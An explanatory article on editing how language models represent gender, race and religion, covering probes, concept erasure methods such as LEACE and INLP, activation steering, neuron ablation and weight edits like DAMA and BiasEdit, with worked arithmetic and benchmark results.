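# Editing Gender, Race and Religion Inside Language Models: What Changes and What Breaks

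## How a language model represents gender, race and religion

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another, and what it writes can include judgments about people. Employers, for example, already use language models to screen job applications. To make each prediction, the model computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, some of which vary with the gender, race or religion of the person in the text. Researchers can locate these numbers and change them. An *edit* is any deliberate change to a model's internals that alters how it represents or uses a social category. It can change the numbers the model computes as it runs, or it can change the model's weights, which are set during training and stay fixed as it runs.

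Most edits aim to stop a model from stereotyping or favouring a group, though a few strengthen a category. Both kinds require access to the inside of the model, so most experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download. These models typically have 2 to 70 billion weights, or parameters, and date from 2024 or 2025.

### A nurse and a mother

Many readers would continue both "The nurse said that" and "The mother said that" with "she", although only "mother" specifies a woman. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) gave the nurse sentence to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model assigned a probability of 22.4 percent to "she" and 3.1 percent to "he". When they changed "nurse" to "man", "she" fell to 2.4 percent and "he" rose to 31.5 percent.

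To compute these percentages, the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, 12 in the small version of GPT-2 and 48 in the largest. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, which is how "nurse" can affect what the model computes at "that". Each neuron then computes a single number from a token's list, multiplies a fixed list of its own by that number, and adds the result to the token's list. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. After the last layer, the model scores the final activation against every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities.

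An activation of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and many concepts vary along a line in that space, called a *direction*. The usual way to find a direction is to run a model on text about two groups, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with short descriptions of people marked as male or female, and again with descriptions marked as Black or white. "Nurse" and "mother" both tend to fall on the female side of a gender direction. Much of the difficulty of editing arises because a word's position doesn't show whether it comes from the word's meaning or from a pattern in the training text.

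A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a person's race, from activations. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, trained probes on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama-3.1) to identify which of four ethnic groups a statement was about. The probes were correct about 75 percent of the time. Accuracy also depends on which layer the probe reads. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), a probe for the gender of the name at the end of a message did no better than chance on the activations entering the first layer, but was correct 72 percent of the time at layer 5.

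Probe scores depend on the texts used as much as on the model. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) probed six models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, for gender, race, religion and age. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random text about one group above a random text about the other, so guessing would score 0.5. When every sentence named the group, all 24 combinations of model and attribute scored 1.000. When only 30 percent did, the scores fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

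Most of that drop occurs because 70% of the texts in each group don't name their group. If one text is drawn from each group, the probability that neither names its group is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and in those cases the probe can only guess. A good probe ranks the remaining pairs correctly, so its maximum score is 1 − 0.49/2 = 0.755, however sharply the model separates the groups. A weak probe result may therefore mean that the model is unbiased or only that few of the texts name their group, which matters to anyone trying to show that an edit has removed a category.

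Hu and colleagues searched the last four layers of their models for individual neurons whose output points along a race direction, then identified the words that output makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such neuron favours "Chinese", "China" and "Beijing", while another favours surnames such as Huang and Wang. In all three models, neurons near the Native American direction favour "colonial" and related words. Race appears to be represented across many neurons, mixed with group names, places, languages and history, rather than in a single neuron.

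To separate such mixtures, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, then rebuilds the original activation from the nonzero entries. Training keeps most entries at zero either by penalising nonzero entries or by keeping only the largest ones (*LangFIR*, 2026). Each entry is called a *feature*, and features are usually easier to interpret than neurons.

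These features also carry associations. *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs* (2025) collected the texts that most strongly activate features related to five religions and counted how many concerned crime. In the instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the share was 3.5 percent for Islam and between 2.1 and 2.7 percent for the other four. In Llama-3.1-8B, Hinduism had the highest share at 4.4 percent, and Islam had 3.2 percent. The gaps are small and the order changes from model to model, so a finding about how one model represents a religion is a poor guide to how another does.

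### How the category gets in

A language model learns these links in training, without anyone programming them. Training adjusts the weights over an enormous quantity of text so that the model predicts the next token better, and it tends to keep whatever helps prediction. Vig and colleagues showed the effect of training by comparing a trained model with an untrained one. Their measure of gender bias compares the odds of "he" against "she" before and after a swap such as "nurse" to "man"; in the example above, the odds rise more than ninetyfold. Over 2,873 sentences about occupations, the average proportional increase was 112 for the trained small GPT-2 and 0.12 for the same network with random weights.

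Text links groups to many things. Names go with pronouns, occupations with men or women, ovarian cancer with women, and prostate cancer with men. A résumé without a name can still signal race if it lists Morehouse College, most of whose students are Black. These links depend on more than how often two words appear together. Writers remark on what they find unusual, so "male nurse" is several times more common in print than "female nurse". Models still place "nurse" nearer to women because they draw on all the words around it.

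Some of these links are *factual associations*, true by meaning or by fact, such as "mother" with "she". Others are *stereotypes*, such as "nurse" with "she", where the first word does not determine the second. Training does not distinguish between them, because both improve the model's predictions. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tests them separately, with factual prompts like "The sister is nice, isn't" and stereotyped ones like "The nurse is nice, isn't". It compares three continuations: the expected gender, the opposite gender and a neutral word. Llama-3.1-8B put 91 percent of the weight on the expected gender after factual prompts and 68 percent after stereotyped ones. Researchers disagree about how far the two kinds of link share the same mechanisms inside the model.

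Factual associations are sometimes hard to separate from stereotypes. Veloso and Schütze follow common practice in counting a link from "Mary" to "she" as factual, but they grant that a name can mislead about a person's gender. Statistics are even harder to classify. Most nurses are women, and a model that answers questions about the workforce should be able to draw on this fact, but it does not make "she" correct for the particular nurse in a sentence.

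### Recognising, associating, deciding

A language model can recognise a category without stereotyping anyone, and it can hold a stereotype that doesn't affect its decisions. To separate recognition from association, Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, gave Gemma-2-9B lists of names and lists of professions and asked for a race or gender label on each item. The name task tested whether the model could tell who a name probably belongs to, and its labels matched the accepted answer 94.9 percent of the time for race and 87.3 percent for gender. The profession task tested which race or gender the model associates with a job when nothing in the prompt indicates one. Professions have no accepted answer, so Shan and Mueller measured how far the labels strayed from an even split.

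A model can represent a person's race or gender without using it in a decision. Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview applicants whose résumés differed only in details that signal race or gender. When the prompt warned against bias but did not describe the employer, Mistral Small 24B, a 2025 model, recommended Black and white applicants at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. When the prompt gave the same kind of warning and also described the employer, the gap grew to 11 points in favour of Black applicants, although the résumés signalled race in both cases.

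A probe cannot settle a question about fairness because it only shows that information is present in a model. As Vig and colleagues point out, that information may play no part in the model's output. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the information and see whether the output changes.

### From word lists to working models

The idea of making such changes is older than today's chatbots. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) worked on word embeddings, an earlier technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The paper's lists had 300 numbers each and were learned from Google News articles. Arithmetic on these lists can solve analogies. It completes "man is to king as woman is to" with "queen", but it also completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

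Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", computed the difference within each pair, and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation among the differences. They removed that direction from every word that ought to be neutral, but left it in words that are gendered by definition. "Nurse", for example, ended up equally far from "he" and "she". Crowd workers judged 19 percent of the top 150 he–she analogies to be stereotyped before the edit and 6 percent after it. The embedding originally completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and after the edit it gave "physician". It still matched ovarian cancer with prostate cancer, and its scores on standard tests barely changed.

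The result was good, but it depended on a list of words that were allowed to keep their gender. The team picked 218 by hand with the help of dictionary definitions, then used a classifier to extend the list to 6,449. They conceded that the choice was subjective and should ideally vary with the application. They also anticipated a small loss of meaning, since an edit that fully equalises "grandfather" and "grandmother" removes the fact that only "grandfather" is also a verb for exempting something from a new rule.

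In a modern language model, the activation for "nurse" changes with the sentence around it, so there is no fixed list of words to correct. Vig and colleagues therefore looked for the parts of the model that carry the bias. They ran GPT-2 on a sentence with "man", recorded the value of one component, inserted that value into a run on the same sentence with "nurse", and measured how much the pronoun prediction shifted. Most components had little effect. In a related test on sentences with two workers and one pronoun, changing 10 of the 144 attention heads in the small version of GPT-2 had as much effect as changing all of them.

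That finding gave researchers a target for their edits. They can now switch off a neuron, feature or direction (*ablation*), add a multiple of a direction while the model runs (*steering*), or move activations to the midpoint between two groups (*affine concept editing*).

### What would count as fairer

Suppose a synagogue uses a language model to choose whom to interview for executive director. Fairness can mean equal outcomes, where the model recommends the same share of women as of men. It can also mean giving the same answer to both inputs in a *counterfactual pair*, which differ only in the signal of a person's category. For example, changing Daniel to Danielle on an application should not change the recommendation. Finally, it can mean treating people differently where a difference is relevant. The synagogue example comes from a set of legal questions in *Fairness through Difference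 Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025). US law generally forbids hiring by religion, but a synagogue filling this post may restrict its search to Reform Jews, so a model that ignores religion gets the case wrong.

These senses can easily conflict. Suppose 40 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants have run an organisation before, and the model recommends exactly those 60 people. An application gets the same answer whether the name on it is Daniel or Danielle, but men get interviews at twice the rate of women. Changing "Reform Jew" to "Presbyterian" on an application, however, may properly change the answer.

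Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups identically. Some answers in their own test are contestable. For example, their answer key lists Black Americans as the group that efforts to raise representation among management analysts should focus on, and an opponent of affirmative action would mark that answer wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this and tell users to pick the parts of the test that match their values.

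Models do poorly on such questions, though they may have the knowledge to answer them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, had ten models decide whether a group difference mattered before answering. This beat every other prompting method at identifying relevant differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models tend to fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. They also found neurons linked to equal treatment and others linked to recognizing relevant differences. Switching off the first group reduced correct equal-treatment answers by 35 percent on average, while switching off the second reduced correct answers about relevant differences by 17 percent. If that holds up, an edit could change which idea of fairness a model applies, as well as what it associates with a group.

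Researchers often use three benchmarks to study these edits. BBQ asks questions about short texts, such as which of two visitors to a lawyer's office, one with a briefcase and one in a wheelchair, could not follow the discussion. Only some versions of the text contain the answer, and BBQ checks whether the model uses it when it is there and otherwise says that it cannot tell. StereoSet offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated completion of a sentence and records which one the model chooses. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which researchers run before and after an edit to see whether the edit has damaged the model.

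Editing a model so that its representation of "nurse" is equally close to "he" and "she" raises three questions. The first is what else the edit breaks, from the model's use of "she" for a mother to its general ability. The second is whether decisions about real applicants become fairer, and in which sense. The third is who decides whether the trade-off is worth making.

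## How the edits are made

To edit a category, researchers have to find where a model represents it and decide what to put there instead. Some edit a direction in the activations, some edit individual neurons or features, and some change the weights. These approaches overlap. A neuron adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the activation, so switching it off moves the activation along a single direction. One well-known weight edit also removes directions, but it makes the removal permanent by multiplying it into the weights.

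### Moving an activation along a line

The simplest edit starts from a direction, the difference between two groups' average activations. Shrinking it to length 1 gives u. For any activation v, the dot product v·u (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products) gives the position of v along that direction. This position is the *projection* of v. Ablation subtracts (v·u)u from v, which sets the projection to zero and leaves everything at right angles to u as it was. Affine concept editing moves the projection to a chosen value b instead:

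v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' average projections.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two can show the arithmetic. Let u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. Suppose the average projection is 4 for one group's texts and 1 for the other's, so the midpoint b is 2.5. The activation v = (5, 2) has a projection of 5 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.6, which is 2.1 above the midpoint. The midpoint edit subtracts 2.1u, or (1.26, 1.68), and gives (3.74, 0.32). Zeroing makes a shift more than twice as long, subtracting 4.6u, or (2.76, 3.68), to give (2.24, −1.68).

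Both edits remove the same information by giving every activation the same projection onto u, 2.5 in one edit and 0 in the other. The projection then no longer shows which group the text was about. During training, the later layers mostly received projections between about 1 and 4, a range that includes 2.5 but not 0.

Karvonen and Marks first tried zeroing the race and gender directions. This worked in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suspect Gemma-3's unusually large activations caused the failure. They switched to the midpoint edit, which they credit to Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, and the Gemma-3 models kept working.

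In the full method, they average over every token of the texts at each layer. They divide each entry of the difference between the averages by that entry's standard deviation, so that a few highly variable entries can't dominate, and then scale the result to length 1. While the model runs, they apply the edit to every token at every layer. They take the directions from short synthetic texts and apply them to real résumés, so the edit has to work on quite different material.

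They also corrected race and gender together by subtracting both corrections from the same activation. If the two directions are at right angles, both projections land exactly on their midpoints. Otherwise, each correction moves the other projection slightly away from its midpoint.

### One direction or many

A category rarely lies along a single line. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out that after one direction is gone, a new classifier can often still recover the category from what remains. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeats the removal:

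1. Train a linear classifier, which scores each activation by a weighted sum of its entries, to predict the category.
2. Remove from every activation the part that this classifier uses.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and continue until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

For a category with two values, each round of editing removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on GloVe, a set of word embeddings, using 7,500 words that lean male, 7,500 that lean female and 7,500 neutral ones. Before the edit, a linear classifier separated male from female words perfectly. Afterwards, a linear classifier was right 49.3 percent of the time, about chance, though a nonlinear classifier still did far better.

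A category can also remain detectable within part of a dataset after it has been hidden across the whole. For example, after INLP hides gender across all professions, a classifier trained only on nurses may still distinguish women from men. In their biography experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

INLP's thirty-five rounds remove a lot of information, some of it unrelated to gender. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compares INLP with a single projection along the difference between the group averages. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and disturbed other relations between words less, with more words keeping the same nearest neighbours. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test of associations between sets of words.

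A theorem explains how one projection can replace 35. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a category is hidden from every linear classifier if and only if all the groups have the same average activation. A category is hidden if no linear classifier can use the activation to achieve a lower training loss (the penalty for wrong or overconfident answers) than it could by always giving the same answer.

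The proof uses the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a group equals its score at the group's average activation. For the usual loss functions, the classifier's loss over a group is at least as large as it would be if every member were at that average. If all the groups have the same average, a linear classifier therefore can't use the activations to tell them apart. INLP removes the direction a classifier used, which usually differs from the line between the group averages, so some difference between the averages remains and the next classifier can use it. Projecting out the direction of that line makes the averages equal in one step.

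Many edits can make the averages equal. Setting every activation to zero would do it, but the model would be useless. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the smallest change that works, as measured by the average squared distance between old and new activations. Its formula is

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − m)

where m is the average of all the activations. W rescales the space so that the activations spread equally in every direction, P keeps only the part that correlates with the category, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The formula then subtracts what remains from the original activation.

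With two groups, LEACE moves each activation parallel to the line that joins the group averages. Plain projection does too, but it calculates how far to move each activation using only its position along that line. LEACE uses a weighted sum that also accounts for how the other dimensions vary together. Both group averages end up at the overall average, m, which is the midpoint if the groups are the same size. The theorem covers any number of groups, so a researcher could also apply it to five religions, where equalising the averages takes up to four directions.

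By this standard, Karvonen and Marks's method is only approximate, because they rescale the direction and then project along the rescaled version, which leaves a small gap between the group averages. They had a practical reason for avoiding older methods such as LEACE, which learns from activations that each carry a label. Labelling is easy when one activation summarises a whole sentence, but in a model that works token by token, there is no clear way to decide whether the word "managed" on a woman's résumé should be labelled female.

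An edit at one layer may not last, since attention heads at the next layer can bring the category back from other tokens. Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer in turn, a procedure they call *concept scrubbing*.

Erasure makes groups indistinguishable, which is not always the aim. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, give the example of toxic language. A model that can't tell toxic text from harmless text may produce more toxic text. Its developers want to move toxic activations to where the harmless ones are, which Singh and colleagues call steering. They proved that the smallest steering edit that makes the two groups' averages match is to add the difference between the averages to every activation in the group being moved.

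In the earlier example, steering from the group averaging 4 to the group averaging 1 subtracts 3u from v and gives (3.2, −0.4). The projection falls from 4.6 to 1.6, so an activation that was 0.6 above its old group's average is now 0.6 above the new one's. Steering therefore preserves differences within a group, which the midpoint edit removes. However, steering requires knowing which group a text belongs to. Singh and colleagues also derived a version that matches the groups' spread as well as their averages, because groups with the same average can still be spread differently.

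### Choosing neurons and features

The hard part of editing neurons or sparse autoencoder features is choosing which ones to change. A model with 8 billion parameters has several hundred thousand neurons, and a sparse autoencoder has thousands of features at each layer. Unlike a direction, which can point anywhere, the neurons are fixed by the time training ends.

*Attribution* ranks features by their effect on the output. Suppose a model labels "nurse" as "Female" with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.4 when one feature is off. That feature's effect is log 0.8 − log 0.4, or about 0.69. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every feature, so researchers estimate it from gradients, which show how the output responds to a tiny change in each feature. A single calculation gives the gradients for all the features. A gradient taken at one point can give a poor estimate if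 a feature's effect levels off as the feature's value grows. The usual remedy, *integrated gradients*, raises the features from zero to their actual values in steps, averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each feature's average by its actual value.

*Correlation* ranks features by how closely their activity tracks mentions of a group, regardless of their effect on the output. Shan and Mueller compared the correlation and attribution rankings in Gemma-2-9B, using 400 names, 41 professions and the top 100 features per layer from each ranking. They also tested the features on both lists and those only on the attribution list. They expected correlated features to respond to the group in the prompt and attributed features to drive the label in the answer. Attribution worked better for race and gender stereotypes about professions. Correlation worked better for assumptions about how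 much education a job requires, where removing the attributed features made the bias worse. Researchers therefore have to test which ranking works better for each bias.

The choice of neurons depends on the prompts as well as the ranking. Veloso and Schütze used integrated gradients to find neurons behind stereotyped answers, since someone trying to reduce stereotyping would start there. But some neurons ranked highly whichever prompts they used. One in the last layer of Olmo-7B, an open model from 2024, makes "spokesman" and "handsome" more likely and "she", "her" and "woman" less likely. It ranked highly for pronouns after words like "nurse", which are stereotypically female, and after words like "sister", which are female by definition. Selecting neurons with stereotyped prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that they affect only stereotypes.

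Other researchers try to find neurons that respond to one group alone. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) sorts neurons into feminine, masculine and gender-neutral sets. For each neuron, it compares one gender's sentences with all the others on three measures: the difference in average activity relative to its spread, the odds that the neuron is active at all, and the proportional difference in average activity. It assigns a neuron to a gender only if that gender has the highest combined score and passes a threshold.

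To test the sets of neurons, the researchers switched off those for two gender forms and asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite sentences in the third. In one of their datasets, most of the neurons they found were in the first three layers of both models. That is expected from a method that looks for activity in response to gendered words, because the early layers process those words first.

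*Set difference* starts from the observation that most of the neurons that matter for a prompt help the model read the question or write a number, and have nothing to do with race. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much a buyer should offer for an item, and changed only the seller's name. The model suggested lower prices for names associated with Black Americans, such as Jamal Washington, than for names associated with white Americans, such as Hunter Becker.

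Ma and colleagues scored each neuron by multiplying its activity by its outgoing weights, and averaged the scores over the names in each group. They took the top 40 percent of neurons for the Black-associated names, excluded any that were also in the top 35 percent for the white-associated names, and switched off those that remained. On the same prompts, the average gap in suggested prices shrank from 0.59 standard deviations to 0.07 and reversed direction. They also tried switching off the attention heads through which later tokens attended most strongly to the name, which left a gap of 0.17.

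The thresholds always select at least 5 percent of the neurons, because even if the neurons ranked identically for both groups, those between the 35 and 40 percent marks would qualify. Some of the selected neurons may therefore differ only trivially between the groups. The smaller price gap shows that the selected neurons together affect the bias, but not that each one does.

Very high scores need similar caution. *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) ranks neurons by how much more active they are on biased text than on comparison text, and reports ratios above 700,000. A ratio that large may only mean that the neuron was almost inactive on the comparison text.

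A person can check a selection of features by reading what activates each one. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a test with a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. Some of the features that influenced the classifier responded to medical or academic terms, while others detected "he" or women's names. A person can keep the medical features and switch off the ones for names, a method known as SHIFT. The same test was hardly possible with raw neurons, because nobody could tell from a neuron's activity whether it concerned gender or profession.

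*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) draws up the shortlist with less computation. It trains a simple classifier that can use only a few features and ranks them by the size of their weights. A person then picks out the ones about gender. The edited classifier identified professions about as accurately as SHIFT did, and its answers revealed little about gender. In both methods, human judgment partly replaces labelled data, which helps when gender and profession are so closely linked in the training texts that labels alone can't separate them.

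To edit a chosen neuron, software sets its value to zero each time the model computes it. To edit chosen features, the software converts the activation into features, sets the chosen ones to zero and converts the result back. Setting a feature to zero is less drastic than setting a direction to zero, because most features are already at zero. Shan and Mueller add that if the autoencoder is well trained, setting a feature to zero is equivalent to setting the matching part of the activation to its average.

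Steering uses the same tools to turn a component up or down. Hu and colleagues asked their three models to infer a patient's race from clinical notes that gave only indirect clues, such as a language or a country. Qwen and Llama most often erred by labeling white patients as Asian, and Mistral by labeling them as Black. Amplifying the neurons linked to explicit mentions of race removed that wrong label from these cases in all three models, while amplifying neurons linked to indirect clues removed it from only some of them. So the neurons that respond to a stated race also influence the models' guesses when race is not stated.

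### Rewriting the weights

Edits to activations need extra software whenever the model runs, but an edit to the weights produces an ordinary model file that runs without it. *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2023) introduced a weight edit called DAMA for Meta's first LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters.

Limisiewicz and colleagues first looked for the layers to change. They gave the model prompts about people in various professions and scrambled the profession by adding noise to its tokens. Then, one layer at a time, they restored the original output of the part that contains the layer's neurons and measured how far the preference for "he" or "she" returned. In the 7-billion-parameter model, which has 32 layers, restoration had the most effect in the first few layers at the profession itself and in layers 18 to 25 at the last token,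 just before the model chooses a pronoun. The early layers match those that You and colleagues found by looking for activity. Gender enters the model in these early layers, and the later layers turn it into a word. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited the later layers because these seemed to carry less factual information about gender.

A layer multiplies its neurons' values by a matrix of weights, W, and adds the result to the activation. For each prompt, Limisiewicz and colleagues calculated what this result would have to be for the model to produce "he", "she" or "they". They then used a statistical method, partial least squares, to find the directions in the layer's actual output that correlate most closely with those targets. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they removed 256 directions, whereas many activation edits use only one.

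A matrix, P, performs the removal. If x is the list of the neurons' values, the layer's output is Wx and the edited output is P(Wx). Since P(Wx) equals (PW)x, replacing W with PW is enough to make the edit. The model keeps the same number of weights and runs at the same speed. But the edit affects only what the changed layers add to the activation, so gender information that earlier layers have already written there remains.

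To measure the result, they used scores that Bolukbasi and colleagues had collected for professions. Each profession has one score for factual gender and another for stereotype, both running from −1 for female to 1 for male. "Lifeguard", for example, scores 0 for fact and 0.6 for stereotype. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted the equation

P(he) − P(she) = a × stereotype + c × fact + constant

to the model's answers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a was 0.235, so moving from the most female stereotype to the most male one widened the gap between "he" and "she" by 47 percentage points. After the edit, a was −0.005. Most of the factual effect, c, disappeared too. In the 65-billion-parameter model the edit was weaker, and a fell only from 0.249 to 0.185.

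Scores on other tests changed much less. WinoBias tests whether a model can tell which of two workers a pronoun refers to. Before the edit, the smaller model was 40.3 points more accurate when the correct answer fitted a stereotype, and afterward the difference was still 31.5 points. DAMA had nearly eliminated the stereotype from the kind of sentence its designers used to build the edit, but the model could still reach stereotyped answers in other ways.

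*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents 2DAMA, a later version of their method that is meant to keep factual gender information. It replaces partial least squares with LEACE, so nobody has to decide in advance how many directions to remove. It also uses two sets of prompts, one that places 219 professions such as "salesperson" in sentences like "The salesperson laughed because", and another that does the same with 13 pairs such as "king" and "queen". The method compares how strongly each candidate direction carries the stereotype and the factual signal, and leaves in place those that mainly carry the factual signal.

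In theory, erasing the stereotype would leave factual gender intact if the two signals were independent and occupied perpendicular parts of the space. Limisiewicz and colleagues consider this unlikely in a real model, so they set the cut-off by experiment, without that guarantee.

*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a second, smaller network to edit the model's weights. It uses sets of three sentences from StereoSet, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" and the same sentence with "determined" or "fish" in place of "soft". The goal is to make the model assign equal probability to the "soft" and "determined" versions. For a batch of such sentences, *BiasEdit* computes the gradient, which shows how each weight affects the gap between the two probabilities. The editor network takes this gradient and outputs an amount to add to each weight. Training penalizes the editor for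 any gap that remains and for any change in the probability of the "fish" version. The second penalty is meant to preserve the model's general language ability.

With BiasEdit, Xu and colleagues edited only the last few layers and used a single editor for gender, race and religion together. They measured how often each model preferred the stereotyped sentence to its opposite, with 50 percent as the ideal. In Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model, the figure fell from 72 to 49 percent for gender, from 65 to 54 percent for race and from 61 to 51 percent for religion. INLP, which they ran for comparison, reduced the gender figure only to 68 percent and did not improve the other two. BiasEdit had an advantage because it trained on sentences of the same form as the test, although the key words were different. It also weakened the model's ability to tell sensible sentences from nonsense.

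An edit that pushes a model towards 50 percent can overshoot and leave it favouring the opposite of the stereotype. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that after editing with BiasEdit, Llama-3-8B chose the stereotyped sentence about professions only 40 percent of the time. The paper's own method, BiasUnlearn, trains the model to make stereotyped sentences less likely and their opposites more likely, while a third term keeps it close to the original on unrelated text. If the score for a category falls below 50 percent during training, the two sets of sentences swap roles. On Llama-3-8B, BiasUnlearn lowered the overall share of stereotyped choices from 68 to 52 percent.

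BiasUnlearn stores its changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. Liu and colleagues found that an adapter trained on a base model also reduced bias in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. They take this as a sign that the stereotypes form during initial training and remain after later adjustments.

### Data, undoing and access

| What changes | Labelled data | How to undo it | Access |
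|---|---|---|---|
| A direction | Texts or words for each group | Stop applying the edit | Activations, while the model runs |
| Neurons or features | Texts or names for each group, or a person to read the features | Stop applying the edit | Activations, plus gradients for attribution |
| Weights | Sentence pairs, or words with gender scores | Reload the original weights or remove the adapter | The weights themselves |

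The amount of labelled data needed depends more on the individual method than on its family. Ma and colleagues needed 64 names, whereas You and colleagues used 6,880 training sentences per gender in the larger of their two datasets. BiasEdit and BiasUnlearn used StereoSet's 3,526 test sentences for training. Using features can reduce the number of labels needed, but only if someone has already trained a sparse autoencoder for the model.

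The data are also uneven across categories. The part of StereoSet used in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* has 962 examples about race, 255 about gender and only 79 about religion. An edit for religion is therefore based on much less data, and any test of it is less precise.

Edits to activations are the easiest to undo. You et al. switched neurons off, generated their sentences and restored the model before each new condition. A deployer could likewise apply an edit when the model screens applicants and drop it when the model answers questions about history. Anyone who takes over the model can also drop the edit by removing the extra software that applies it. Edits to weights are stored in the model file, so anyone who copies the file gets them too. A user with a record of BiasEdit's changes could subtract them, but DAMA multiplies the weights by a projection, which discards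 information that cannot be recovered from the edited weights alone.

A customer who can only send text to a company's server and get text back cannot make any of these edits. Karvonen and Marks found hiring bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they could apply their edit only to the four open models in their study. For a closed model, the developer would have to make the edit or offer customers a way to switch it on.

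## Whether the category is gone after it is erased

Researchers usually check an erasure by training a new probe on the edited activations, and they count the category as erased if the probe does no better than guessing. But a probe may also fail because it can't detect the form in which the category remains. The proof behind LEACE covers only linear probes, which add up weighted entries of the activations. A nonlinear classifier may still recover the category, and so may the later layers of the language model, which are nonlinear.

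### What equal averages leave behind

Suppose an activation has only two entries. Half of the texts about women give (1, 1) and the other half give (−1, −1). Half of the texts about men give (1, −1) and the other half give (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. Yet multiplying the two entries gives 1 for every text about a woman and −1 for every text about a man.

Two neurons can make this difference readable by a linear probe. The first outputs the sum of the two entries when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. The second does the same with the signs of the entries reversed. For women, one neuron outputs 2 and the other 0, while for men both output 0. The two outputs therefore add up to 2 for women and 0 for men, which any linear probe can read. Applying LEACE again after this layer would equalise the averages, but neurons in the next layer could expose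 the difference again.

*LEACE* acknowledges that hiding a category from a set of classifiers stops a model from using it only if those classifiers are expressive enough compared with the model. The paper's case for linear erasure is empirical. Networks seem to represent many concepts linearly, so removing those linear representations may be enough in practice.

### When the classifier is linear too

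The classifier that reads the edited activations may be linear, like the last step of a language model, which scores the tokens. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether linear erasure is enough in that case. A log-linear classifier computes one weighted sum for each possible answer and turns the sums into probabilities. Activations are *log-linearly guarded* if no such classifier can predict the category better with them than without them.

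For yes-or-no decisions, the protection mostly holds, because the decisions could be used as a probe. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply for a job, and a linear classifier accepts 60 percent of the men and 50 percent of the women. Someone who guesses that everyone accepted is a man and everyone rejected is a woman is right 55 percent of the time. If no linear probe can beat 50 percent, the acceptance rates must be equal.

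This argument requires a guarantee about accuracy, but LEACE's guarantee is about training loss. In the example with four clusters, a linear classifier could select only the activations near (1, 1), which would include half of the women and none of the men, even though both groups have the same average activation.

A linear classifier with more than two possible answers can reveal the category completely, even from guarded activations. With four answers, it can assign a different one to each cluster, so anyone who sees the answer knows the gender. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on biographies, using activations from BERT, a 2018 language model from Google. They used a method called RLACE to hide gender from linear classifiers, then trained new classifiers to reveal it. Classifiers with four to eight possible answers recovered almost all of the gender information.

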